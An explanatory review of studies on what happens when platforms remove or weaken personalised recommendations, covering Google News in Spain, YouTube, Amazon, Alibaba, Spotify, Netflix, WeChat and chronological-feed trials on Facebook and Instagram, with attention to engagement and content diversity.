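When Google News closed, readers went directly to the front pages of outlets they already knew. For the largest outlets, these visits almost made up for the article views lost from Google News. The shift also benefited them commercially, because front pages bring in a large share of advertising revenue. The bigger newspapers had been the main supporters of the law. Few people visited the front pages of smaller outlets, so those outlets lost almost a quarter of their page views from Google News users.

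Time spent reading at news outlets fell by about 16%, more than page views did, so Google News was probably not generating mostly quick, worthless clicks.

#### Which stories people stopped reading

The loss was greatest for recent stories and for subjects that a reader's usual newspapers covered poorly. Athey and colleagues measured how well those newspapers supplied reader $i$ with topic $d$ on day $t$, compared with newspapers in general:

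$$r_{idt} = \frac{\sum_n y_{in}\, s_{ndt}}{\sum_n y_{in}} - \frac{\sum_n y_n\, s_{ndt}}{\sum_n y_n}$$

Here $s_{ndt}$ is the share of newspaper $n$'s articles that day that are about the topic, $y_{in}$ is how much the reader uses that newspaper, and $y_n$ is how much everyone uses it. A negative value means the topic is scarce for this reader. For example, financial news is scarce for someone who reads only a sports paper, even if other papers cover it heavily.

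Reading of breaking stories on topics the reader's own newspapers rarely covered fell by almost 70%, compared with less than 20% for older stories on topics those newspapers covered well. When the researchers separated the influences, how little the reader's own newspapers covered the topic mattered most, followed by how recent the story was and then by whether it was hard news (anything except sport and celebrities). People had mainly lost a way to find news their own newspapers left out, since a topic's scarcity across all newspapers made little difference.

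#### Diversity by outlet and by topic

Before the closure, people who read about Catalan independence through Google News spread their reading across more outlets than they did when they went to news sites directly. The average Herfindahl index, where 1 means all reading went to one outlet, was 0.53 through Google News and 0.80 through direct visits. The index was also lower through Google News for every other topic listed. Since readers moved to direct visits after the closure and smaller outlets lost the most, both individual and aggregate diversity of outlets very likely fell, although this comparison does not measure how each person's overall mix changed.

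The three most-read topics made up about 30% of reading through Google News, compared with 20% of reading through direct visits. Google News seems to have sent people to many outlets to read about the same few big stories. Its closure could therefore have reduced the variety of outlets people read without reducing the variety of subjects.

#### How far to trust the estimate

The matching could exaggerate the effect if Google News users were generally keener on news than other people. It would then tend to pair Google News users who were reading less than usual in early 2015 with other people who were reading more than usual. In the previous autumn, the Google News users would have read more than the people they were matched with even if the closure had no effect. Matching on about ten weeks of reading reduces this problem, and the researchers got qualitatively similar results when they matched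 people on their reading before the closure instead.

In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil reached a similar estimate from different data, visits to whole news sites. They compared Spanish outlets with French and German ones and found that the closure reduced daily visits to the Spanish outlets by 8% to 14%. Outlets with fewer visitors again lost more. The comparison would be misleading if something else had reduced Spanish news reading that winter. Athey and colleagues' estimate would not have this problem because they compared Spanish readers with each other.

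Majó-Vázquez, Cardenal and Gonzalez-Bailon (2017), in *Digital news consumption and copyright intervention*, compared news consumption before and after the law and found no discernible effect on outlets' reach. This could be consistent with a fall in visits, because reach usually means the number of people who visit an outlet at least once in a given period. If everyone still visits but does so less often, reach stays the same.

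Majó-Vázquez and colleagues found that news consumption became more fragmented. This could happen even if each person read fewer outlets, because readers who had shared a starting point went back to their own favourites, which differed.

Newer news sites have also been vulnerable to changes in Facebook's feed. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared the visitors that news sites received from Facebook with those they received from Twitter. After Facebook demoted "engagement bait", newer sites lost visitors from Facebook relative to Twitter. Chiou and Tucker found no evidence of such a loss after another change, which promoted posts from friends. The comparison assumes that Twitter traffic was unaffected, which would be wrong if sites that lost visitors from Facebook put more effort into Twitter. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between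 2021-2024* (2025) also points out that platforms often introduce such changes gradually and around major events such as elections, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

### YouTube's cut in conspiracy recommendations

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending "borderline" videos and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. It left the videos on the site, so people could still search for them or post links to them elsewhere.

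YouTube said in June 2019 that watch time from these recommendations had fallen by more than 50%, and in December it raised the figure to 70%, according to Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid's *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020). These figures don't include viewing that came from outside recommendations.

In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020), Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues looked for effects outside YouTube. They counted links to four groups of videos in a sample of 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from October 2018 to May 2019. The table shows how each group's average share of all YouTube links changed after the announcement.

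| Videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 6,752 videos labelled as conspiracy content | −21% | −41% |
| All videos from 80 conspiracy-oriented channels | +29% | +5% |
| Videos from 69 "alternative" political channels | −5% | −19% |
| Mainstream news videos | +46% | +19% |

The researchers then ran an interrupted time series analysis that accounted for the total number of YouTube links and the previous day's sharing. After the announcement, links to the labelled conspiracy videos fell by about 0.7% a day, and links to the alternative political channels fell by about 0.3% a day. Links to videos from the conspiracy-oriented channels jumped by about 16% on Reddit and did not change significantly on Twitter.

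Mainstream news was meant to be an unaffected comparison, but it may have gained some of the recommendations that other videos lost. On Twitter, the rise in its share of YouTube links can also be explained by a drop in links to other videos. On 1 February YouTube ended a tool that automatically tweeted creators' new videos, and YouTube links fell from 0.88% to 0.58% of tweets between the two periods. As a share of all tweets, links to mainstream news videos fell by about 4%.

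The biggest problem is that Faddoul and colleagues built the list of conspiracy videos by running a classifier on videos that YouTube recommended between October 2018 and February 2020. Once YouTube stopped recommending new conspiracy videos, they were unlikely to enter the list, however often people shared them. Links to the listed videos would therefore have declined even if people were sharing as many conspiracy videos as before.

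Links to videos from conspiracy-oriented channels did not decline. This group is a useful check because it included videos whether or not YouTube recommended them. Links to videos from alternative political channels did decline, but mostly from the middle of May, whereas YouTube had cut its recommendations of those videos from 7.8% of the total to 0.4% in February. A three-month delay is possible but makes the connection less convincing.

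Buntain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the conspiracy-oriented channels did well on Reddit. The channels may have made milder videos or deleted the worst ones. YouTube may also have replaced the videos it stopped recommending with milder ones from the same channels. If so, viewers lost particular videos but still saw the same creators. The researchers could not check this because YouTube does not disclose which videos it stopped recommending or what it showed instead.

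The study is reasonable evidence that cutting recommendations did not lead people to share much more elsewhere in protest. It is weak evidence that the cut reduced sharing, and it did not measure viewing or diversity.

### How many clicks a recommendation causes

Sharma and colleagues used surges of visitors to individual Amazon products to estimate how many clicks the site's recommendations cause, since Amazon did not remove them. Their records covered 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages by 2.1 million people between September 2013 and May 2014. They studied the "Customers who bought this also bought" links, which are the same for every visitor to a product's page.

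The method works as follows:

1. Find products whose visits suddenly jump to at least five times their usual level and at least five times the level of the day before. There were 4,774 such surges.
2. Keep a surge only if direct visits to every product recommended on the page stayed fairly flat. Over the preceding week and the day of the surge, they could vary by at most 30% of the size of the surge. This left 4,314 surges.
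3. Divide the extra clicks on recommendations by the extra visits to get the rate at which recommendations cause clicks. It was about 3%.
4. Apply that rate to the product's ordinary visitors, and compare the result with the number of clicks they actually made.

Suppose a novel usually gets 100 visits a day, and those visitors click on recommended books 12 times. The author then appears on television, visits rise to 1,100 and clicks rise to 42. (The numbers are invented to match the overall estimate.) The extra 1,000 visits bring 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendations cause three of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day. The other nine come from people who were already interested in the recommended books and would have found them anyway.

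In general, the share of clicks that the recommendations cause is

$$\lambda = \frac{\rho\, v}{r}$$

where $\rho$ is the rate from the surges, $v$ is the usual number of visits and $r$ is the usual number of clicks. Sharma and colleagues estimate that $\lambda$ is about 25%. Recommendations of all kinds accounted for roughly 30% of visits to product pages, so if the same share applied to all of them, they would cause about 8% of visits. A randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which the researchers cite, found that recommendations raised page views by 5% to 9%.

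#### Why the estimate might be an upper bound

Sharma and colleagues regard 25% as an upper bound on what Amazon would lose by removing all its recommendations, for two reasons. First, the formula applies the 3% rate to all ordinary visitors, although some of them would have looked for the recommended product anyway. Second, the method covers only one page at a time, and someone who expects to see related products on a page may not bother to search for them. If Amazon removed every recommendation, shoppers would learn to search more and would find many of the products they already knew about.

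The argument is sensible, but it depends on people in the surge being as ready to click on recommendations as ordinary visitors. People who come to look at one book because of a television programme may have little interest in browsing, in which case both the 3% and the 25% would be too low for ordinary visitors. The researchers found that surges attracted somewhat more people with a strong interest in the product's category, but those people could be either eager to browse or set on one item. Stricter limits on changes in direct visits also tend to leave products with less interesting recommendations in the sample. With the loosest limit, the estimated rate was about 4%.

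The bound also leaves out people who would visit Amazon less often if browsing became less enjoyable. Evidence from a Facebook outage suggests that such indirect effects can matter. *Competitive vs. Complementary Effects in Online Social Networks and News Consumption* uses hourly data from a major news website, which lost visitors during the outage and for some time afterwards. The site lost more of the visitors who normally arrived through search engines or by typing its address than of those who came through Facebook links, in absolute numbers. People may see a story on Facebook and look it up later. If so, counting clicks on Facebook links greatly understates how much traffic Facebook contributes.

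The outage lasted only a few hours and took down all of Facebook, including conversations with friends, so it was very different from permanently removing recommendations. Still, other news sites saw similar effects and shopping sites saw no major ones, so a general internet problem probably doesn't explain the results. If Amazon's recommendations also prompt people to come back later, removing them could have a larger effect than the upper bound suggests.

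### What people replaced and what they lost

| Change | Engagement | Individual diversity | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' likes less visible | Fell overall, with some shift to friends' posts and trending topics | Fell | Probably fell, as niche content lost engagement |
| Zhihu adopts social filtering | Question subscriptions fell and social ties grew | Rose by topic | Rose by topic |
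| Google News closes in Spain | Fell, with some shift to large outlets' front pages | Probably fell by outlet | Fell by outlet |
| YouTube stops recommending some videos | Unclear effect on sharing elsewhere | Not measured | Not measured |
| Amazon removes recommendations (estimated) | At most a quarter of recommendation clicks lost | Not measured | Not measured |

Google News accounted for 24% of its Spanish users' news page views, including views of its own pages, and their total fell by 18% after it shut down. By this rough calculation, readers replaced only about a quarter of what they had read through Google News, while Amazon's shoppers would replace at least three-quarters of their clicks on recommendations.

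The most likely reason is that a shopper who wants a hat can search for one, but a reader can't search for an event they don't know has happened. In Spain, readers replaced much more of their reading on subjects that their usual newspapers covered well, which supports this explanation. A platform whose users mostly know what they want should therefore lose less engagement when it removes recommendations. Reddit probably has both kinds of users, since some people search it for help with a broken dishwasher and others browse r/all without looking for anything in particular.

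Niche content and small outlets are also the hardest to replace, so diversity fell along with engagement on the discussion platform and in Spain. In both cases, people turned partly to what was already popular, such as trending topics and large newspapers. Zhihu's users did not, because the site replaced its topic recommendations with content that reflected other people's varied tastes.

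## Randomised switch-offs in shopping, streaming, news and short video

Several platforms have removed or weakened personalisation for randomly chosen users. The results vary widely, and many of the differences come from what each platform showed instead.

### Popular products in place of personal picks

On an ordinary day in summer 2019, Alibaba, which runs China's largest online shopping platform, stopped using personal data to choose homepage products for about half of 555,800 customers. For the other half, the algorithm continued to use each customer's demographics, browsing, clicks and purchases. Without these data, it could rank products only by popularity. Popularity changed during the day, so customers in the first group did not all see the same products. Tianshu Sun and colleagues report the results in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*.

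The share of displayed products that people clicked on fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun now teaches, customers viewed 33.6% fewer products on the homepage, and the value of purchases made there fell by 81.1%.

The homepage also became much less varied. The number of different products on it fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 took almost 90% of the views. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their homepage sales and leading sellers lost 79%. Because the smaller sellers kept 10% of their sales and the leading ones kept 21%, the smaller sellers' sales roughly halved relative to those of the leading sellers. USC Marshall (2023), the business school where Sun worked at the time, says in a summary that large merchants were not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% fall. It adds that purchases and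 browsing declined most among women, newer customers and people in smaller cities and towns.

The search bar still worked as before. In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues used the same experiment to measure how much of the loss search made up. Through search, customers without personalised recommendations viewed 7% more products, clicked on 6.3% more and spent 6.4% more. This recovered 22% of the lost product views, 7% of the lost clicks and 53% of the lost spending.

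Search recovered so much of the spending because it already brought in far more sales than the homepage recommendations. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that spending through the two routes together fell by about 5%, although clicks fell by about 40%. The 81% figure is correct for the homepage but is a poor guide to what Alibaba as a whole would lose.

This fits the idea that people can replace recommendations fairly easily when they know what they want. Views of clothes on the homepage fell by 91%, and customers viewed 9% more clothes through search. When the homepage showed people less of a category they had recently browsed, they also typed longer and more specific searches. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?*, another retail experiment, found the same substitution, with shoppers relying less on a site's other search tools when it offered recommendations.

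But recommendations can also prompt searches. The popularity feed showed over 320% more groceries and furniture because they appeal to almost everyone, and customers then viewed 26% more of both through search. Someone who sees garbage bags on the homepage may remember that they need some. Removing a recommendation can therefore reduce searches for that product.

The main limitation is that the experiment lasted only a day. Over several months, customers might learn to go straight to the search bar, which would reduce the loss, or they might visit Alibaba less, which would increase it.

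Holtz and colleagues ran a two-week experiment on Spotify that also compared personalised recommendations with popular ones. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Personalised recommendations raised the average number of podcast streams by 28.90%, so replacing them with popular ones would reduce streams by about 22%.

Among people who played at least one podcast, individual listening was less diverse on average for those with personalised recommendations, with 11.51% lower entropy across podcast categories. The diversity of their combined listening was 5.96% higher. Part of the individual difference probably arises because personalisation turned some people into podcast listeners, and they streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each, which lowers the average entropy.

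Personalised picks also seem to have affected what people played from parts of the app that the experiment did not change. The effect faded once the recommendations stopped, which makes it more reasonable to use the experiment to predict what a removal would do.

### Random posts in place of a ranked feed

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied a harsher replacement for the personalised feed on TipTop, a pseudonym for an Indian short-video platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, the platform showed 2 million randomly chosen users random posts in their own language, while another 6 million kept the personalised feed. The main analysis covers 231,814 of these users, who used the platform in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

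For the treated users, TipTop replaced the numbers that normally represent a person's tastes with random ones drawn from around the control group's average. The resulting feed was closer to what an average user might see than to a uniform random sample of everything on the platform, which would probably have driven more people away.

In the first month, users shown random posts spent 35% less time on the platform, a drop of about 2.5 hours from nearly seven. The number of posts they viewed fell by 14%, from 247 to 212, so counting views alone would miss more than half the effect. They spent about a quarter less time on each post, presumably because they skipped more of them.

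Kalra was mainly interested in "toxic" posts, which Google's Perspective software rates as likely to make someone leave a discussion. Most of the toxic posts about politics were hostile to Muslims. The results varied greatly with how much of this material people had seen before the experiment.

| Change in the first month | All users | Fifth with the highest toxic share before | Fifth with the lowest toxic share before |
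|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | −14% | −23% | No fall |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% | −49% | About +30% (from 10 to 13) |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% | −34% | No rise |

Some people saw more toxic content when random posts replaced their personalised feed, because that feed had been showing them less of it. This suggests that turning off personalisation won't protect users in general.

The abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* attributes the fall in views of toxic posts mainly to people with a strong interest in such posts using the platform less. Based on the figures above, the change in the feed seems to have mattered at least as much. If the most exposed users had viewed 23% fewer posts of every kind, their views of toxic posts would have fallen by 23%. They fell by 49%, so more than half of the drop came from a lower proportion of toxic posts among those they saw.

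Treated users' sharing of toxic posts fell less than their viewing, and the average ratio of toxic posts shared to viewed rose by 18%. Kalra interprets this as evidence that people seek out what they like when the algorithm stops supplying it. Treated users did search more, but posts found that way made up only 0.01% of views, so searching can't account for much of the change. A simpler explanation is that some people like to forward a few toxic posts to their WhatsApp groups, and when they see fewer, they forward a larger share of them. Either way, a feed that cuts exposure to toxic posts by a quarter will probably cut their spread by less.

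A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes afterwards, and it was large enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points. The users who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other apps. TipTop's 35% loss is therefore probably larger than the fall in its users' total time on social media. If every platform had to make the same change, each might lose less.

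### An editor in place of an algorithm

A professional editor is a much stronger alternative to an algorithm than random posts are, as Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) found in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, a study of a major German news site's homepage. In an experiment lasting more than 20 weeks, some readers all saw articles in the same order, chosen by an editor. For others, the editor still chose the top three articles, but an algorithm filled the fourth slot with the article each reader seemed most likely to click on and adjusted the order below it.

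Personalisation raised clicks on the fourth slot by only about 4%. The gain across the whole page could be smaller if some readers clicked on that article instead of another.

The average combines very different results for new and regular readers. The algorithm's choices attracted fewer clicks than the editor's when it had little data on a reader, but 18.5% more among readers who had visited 50 times. About two-thirds of readers had visited less often than that. The editor also did better on days with surprising news, when past clicks are a poor guide to what people want to read.

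In a second, accidental experiment, a coding error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data about individual readers for one week, although it still had the old data. Clicks on its choices fell significantly below clicks on the editor's, but the drop was smaller among readers with longer histories. At least in news, a rule against collecting new personal data could do much of the damage of banning personalisation altogether. A site under such a rule would do better to go back to its editor than to keep the weakened algorithm.

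Claussen and colleagues used a Herfindahl index to measure how diverse each reader's clicks were across news categories. Personalisation made the clicks less diverse, and the effect grew as readers visited more often. It appeared only after a delay, which makes sense because the algorithm needs time to learn a reader's habits. Readers who already stuck to a few categories narrowed their reading further.

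This is some of the best evidence for the filter bubble argument, because the researchers could follow the same readers for months and compare them with people who saw the editor's choices. But they measured diversity across categories such as sport and politics. Someone who reads more politics and less sport counts as reading less varied news, even if the political articles represent more points of view.

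### Friends' articles on WeChat

Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, reached a more favourable conclusion about algorithms by separating what people see from what they click on. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, has a channel called Top Stories that recommends articles. A two-week experiment split about 2.1 million users into three equal groups. One saw articles chosen by an algorithm, another saw articles their contacts had shared, with signs of the contacts' approval, and the third saw shared articles without those signs.

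The researchers counted an article as new to a user if the user had not clicked on its topic, one of 60, in the previous month. They also calculated how much each article would add to the entropy of the user's past clicks.

Articles shared by contacts were about 1.3% more likely to be on a new topic than those the algorithm displayed. But the articles people clicked on were 2.8% more likely to be on a new topic in the algorithm group than in the group that saw shared articles without signs of approval. Showing those signs raised that likelihood for shared articles by about 0.7%, not enough to close the gap.

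People generally preferred familiar topics, and their odds of clicking on an article were about half as high if its topic was new to them. The algorithm seems to have been better than friends at finding the new topics a person would click on. A friend who loves chess may share a chess article with everyone they know, while an algorithm can show it to the few who might enjoy it.

It is less clear that the algorithm introduced people to new interests. Users had clicked on an average of only 12.5 articles in the month that defined their old interests, so many topics they already liked would have counted as new. An algorithm with a longer record of their behaviour could appear to broaden their interests by returning to those topics. The differences were also small, though they may understate the real ones because WeChat switched people to algorithmic articles once they had run out of shared ones.

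The result is compatible with the evidence from Zhihu, where social recommendations seemed to broaden people's interests. Zhihu's users could subscribe to new topics over a long period, whereas the WeChat study measured individual clicks over two weeks.

### What Netflix estimates it would lose

One study of Netflix uses a statistical model to estimate what would happen if the company replaced its recommender with a much simpler one. A second study is a real experiment, but it compares two versions of a sophisticated recommender. Netflix employed or paid all the researchers on both studies.

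Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million people in the United States, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. In simplified form, the value of title $j$ to user $i$ on day $t$ is

$$u_{ijt} = A_{it} \cdot B_j + \beta_j R_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $A_{it}$ describes the user's tastes, inferred from past viewing, and $B_j$ describes the title. $R_{ijt}$ is 1 if Netflix recommends the title to that user and 0 if it doesn't, $\beta_j$ is the boost from a recommendation, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is random variation. The user watches the title with the highest value, or nothing if that has a higher value. Once the researchers had estimated the boost, they could simulate different recommendations and calculate how often people would watch something.

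| Simulated replacement | Chance of watching anything on a given day | Herfindahl index of viewing | Gini coefficient of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Matrix factorisation is a personalisation method that Netflix used about ten years earlier. The researchers simulated a basic, untuned version, so the simulation may make the older technology look worse than it was.

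Random recommendations would therefore reduce viewing on Netflix a lot and barely spread the remaining viewing more evenly across titles. Every title would have the same chance of appearing, but a random selection from thousands would include few that a particular person wants. In the model, people can also ignore the recommendations and search for a hit they have heard of.

The two measures of concentration respond differently when the most popular titles gain viewers. The Herfindahl index rises quickly, but the Gini coefficient can stay almost the same if those viewers come from moderately popular titles. This is because the Gini coefficient covers the whole catalogue, most of which attracts few viewers under any system.

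To check the model, the researchers ran an experiment that made some categories of titles more prominent and others less, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of where viewers would go had a correlation of 0.86 with where they went, which is a good result, but the changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests. Filling the homepage with random titles would be a far bigger change, and the experiment is much weaker evidence that the model can predict the effects of that.

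The model also assumes that people would trust random recommendations as much as they trust the current ones. They would probably learn to ignore them, so the researchers suggest that the true losses would probably be larger. Some people might also cancel their subscriptions.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Netflix froze the recommender for some of 8.5 million subscribers and continued to update it for the rest, for 60 days from February to April 2025. Everyone still had personalised recommendations, so the experiment compared up-to-date personalisation with a slightly worse, out-of-date version.

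Subscribers with the updated recommender watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. The Herfindahl index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, while the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

Aridor and colleagues explain this by the amount of data each title generates. When a recommender can't predict well what someone would like, its best option is to suggest a hit. Better technology needs less data to find a title's audience, so it can suggest other titles more often. Hits gain little because the system already matches them well. Obscure titles also gain little, because they still have too few viewers to learn from and few people would like them best. The titles in between gain more because they have enough data for better technology to improve their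 matches.

Subscribers also finished more titles, so the new recommendations do not seem to have added diversity for its own sake. There is no clear evidence that subscribers enjoyed the average title more. They gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of what they played, perhaps because better recommendations led them to try titles they would otherwise have skipped.

The experiment supports part of the model's account, because weaker personalisation led to less viewing and more concentration on hits, but it can't confirm the 16% or 12% estimates. Two months of updates raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. At that rate, about ten years of progress would bring a gain of about 13%, but the model's estimate is 4%. The difference may arise because progress has sped up, because some gains fade, or because the model's estimate is too low.

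### Why diversity rises in some experiments and falls in others

The table restates all results as the effect of removing or weakening personalisation, which reverses the signs for Spotify, the German news site and the Netflix experiment. A dash means no clear result.

| Platform | Replacement | Engagement | Individual diversity | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Popular products | Homepage purchases −81%; roughly −5% including search | — | Fell for products shown |
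| Spotify | Podcasts popular in the user's demographic group | Podcast streams −22% | About 13% higher by category, though not clearly caused by the change | Fell by about 6% by category |
| Indian short-video platform | Random posts | Time −35%; posts viewed −14% | Rose for posts shown | — |
| German news site | Editor's order | Clicks on the fourth slot −4% | Rose for clicks by category | — |
| WeChat | Articles shared by contacts | — | Novelty rose slightly for articles shown and fell slightly for articles clicked | — |
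| Netflix (model) | Random titles | Chance of watching −16% | — | Rose slightly |
| Netflix (model) | Popular titles | Chance of watching −12% | — | Fell sharply by the Herfindahl index |
| Netflix (experiment) | Recommender up to 60 days out of date | Viewing hours −0.4% | 1.2% fewer distinct titles per person | Fell slightly |

The engagement figures cover such different things that they can't be used to rank the platforms by how much they depend on personalisation. The German figure is for one slot on a page, and the Indian figure is for time spent on an entire app.

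Aggregate diversity fell whenever a popularity list replaced the recommender, because the list directed everyone to the same items. Reddit has recently moved the other way, from a popularity list to a recommender, so attention there should spread over more communities if the recommender is good enough.

That condition matters because weak personalisation can concentrate attention almost as much as a popularity list, as the matrix factorisation estimate shows. This may explain why Lee and Hosanagar's experiment on a retail site seems to contradict the others. As Holtz and colleagues describe it, introducing a recommender lowered aggregate diversity and left individual diversity the same or higher. The recommender used collaborative filtering, which tends to favour items with plenty of data. The other group also seems to have had no such recommender, so those shoppers found products in their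 own ways instead of choosing from a single popular list.

The effect on individual diversity depends more on what people would otherwise have seen. An editor's front page mixes politics, sport and business, so an algorithm that follows a reader's past clicks will almost always look narrow by comparison. Someone who opens Netflix without good recommendations may return to a few familiar shows, so personalisation can add variety.

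Some of the disagreement arises because Holtz and colleagues measured variety by category and Aridor and colleagues measured it by title. Personalisation could easily reduce the variety of categories and increase the variety of titles on the same platform.

The length of an experiment also affects what it can detect. On the German site, the narrowing grew over months of repeated visits, so a one-day test like Alibaba's would have missed most of it. Removing personalisation might also take months to broaden someone's reading, since they would still have the interests that the algorithm had encouraged.

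## Randomised trials of chronological feeds on social networks

Researchers have tested replacing personalised feeds with chronological ones in randomised trials on Facebook, Instagram, X and Bluesky. Engagement usually fell or stayed about the same. The effects on what people saw varied more, because each platform's ranking had favoured different things.

### Facebook's internal test

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users, probably about a million people, since Facebook had roughly two billion users at the time. Kantrowitz (2021) reported the results from a leaked document in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes the main findings.

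Without ranking, people hid 50% more posts. They saw more posts from Facebook Groups and twice as many from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. Facebook normally shows far fewer of these page posts because users complain about their quality. Engagement dropped significantly, but people spent longer scrolling, apparently in search of something interesting. They therefore saw more advertisements, and Facebook earned more. Judged only by scrolling time or revenue, the test would have looked successful, though annoyed users might eventually have left.

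People still saw posts from pages they did not follow, so this was not quite a test of a chronological feed. A feed limited to followed accounts might have annoyed people less.

Other internal documents suggest more strongly that removing ranking reduces use. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote a May 2018 presentation in which an employee said that "usage and engagement immediately drops" when Facebook disables ranking. ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021) summarises press coverage of a 2014 test in which people without ranking spent less time on Facebook and posted and interacted less. The rise in scrolling in 2018 may have been temporary, with people looking for good posts at first and giving up later. Techdirt does not report how long the test lasted.

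The documents come from a collection of more than 1,300 that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to Congress. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the 2018 report among those that Gizmodo has since published with redactions. The leak includes only some of Facebook's research, and the company may have run other tests with different results. Haugen blames the algorithm for many of Facebook's harms, so she is unlikely to have picked this report to make ranking look good. Facebook's own researchers may have been less neutral, since the May 2018 presentation describes employees as often taking the value of ranking on faith.

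### The 2020 election trials

The largest published trials took place around the US presidential election of 2020. Guess and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta researchers, gave randomly chosen participants on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the personalised feed. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) says about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. The results appeared in the journal *Science* in 2023.

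People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and liked, shared and commented less. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, so the participants were unusually heavy users and may have had more time to cut than most people. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, misreads the 73% as the fall in time, but Iyer's summary of a companion trial makes the figure's meaning clear.

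Some of that time went to other apps. According to Iyer, people with chronological feeds spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok (up 36%) and 5.63 more hours on YouTube (up 20%) over the study, or about five minutes more a day in total.

The trial also measured the political leaning of the friends, pages and groups whose posts people saw on Facebook. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other two rows. It consists mostly of moderate sources and sources with politically mixed audiences.

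| Source of posts | Personalised feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Opposed | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 33.2% |

The chronological feed reduced the shares of posts from like-minded and opposed sources by about a tenth each, so there were still about 2.6 like-minded posts for every opposed one. If personalised feeds trap people among those who agree with them, one would expect the opposed share to rise instead. The average mix became slightly more even, with entropy across the three groups (like-minded, opposed and neither) rising from 1.46 to 1.49 bits out of a possible 1.58. A companion trial that reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third had a similar result, as most of the freed space went to sources in the "neither" group.

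On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Political content also increased. Because people spent less time on Facebook, the number of untrustworthy posts they saw probably rose by less than the share did. Princeton SPIA reports that untrustworthy content also increased on Instagram, but Iyer describes that change as not statistically significant.

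Another trial in the project removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds but kept the ranking. Time spent fell by only about 5%, and people saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. However, they also seem to have learned less about the news. The chronological feed kept reshares, which may be one reason it contained so much untrustworthy material.

Neither the chronological feed nor the removal of reshares detectably changed political attitudes. People with chronological feeds were no less polarised on issues or hostile to the opposing party than people with personalised ones. They also knew about as much about politics and were about as likely to vote. Three months may be too short to change such attitudes, especially during an election. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) raises another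 possibility, that a chronological feed makes several changes at once whose effects partly cancel out. For example, it may show someone fewer insults but more partisan news. In that paper's trial on X, researchers moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed, which changed how people felt about the opposing party.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm around the 2020 election, some to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the control group's feed changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that this made the personalised feed look better than it normally was.

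Using a separate dataset of links that people viewed on Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the personalised feed than in the chronological one, which means it was more than two-thirds higher in the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of this difference.

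By a rough calculation, the untrustworthy share under Facebook's ordinary algorithm could still be about 22% lower than under a chronological feed. If the ordinary algorithm's share is set at 100, the emergency changes would reduce it to 76, and a chronological feed with the reported gap would be at 76 ÷ 0.591, or about 129.

This probably overcorrects, because it applies the whole 24% fall to a trial that began almost six weeks before the election. The two studies also define untrustworthy sources differently, and the fall may have had causes other than the emergency changes. Bagchi and colleagues make a good case that the published figure is too large for normal times, but their data do not show that the ordinary algorithm was worse than a chronological feed.

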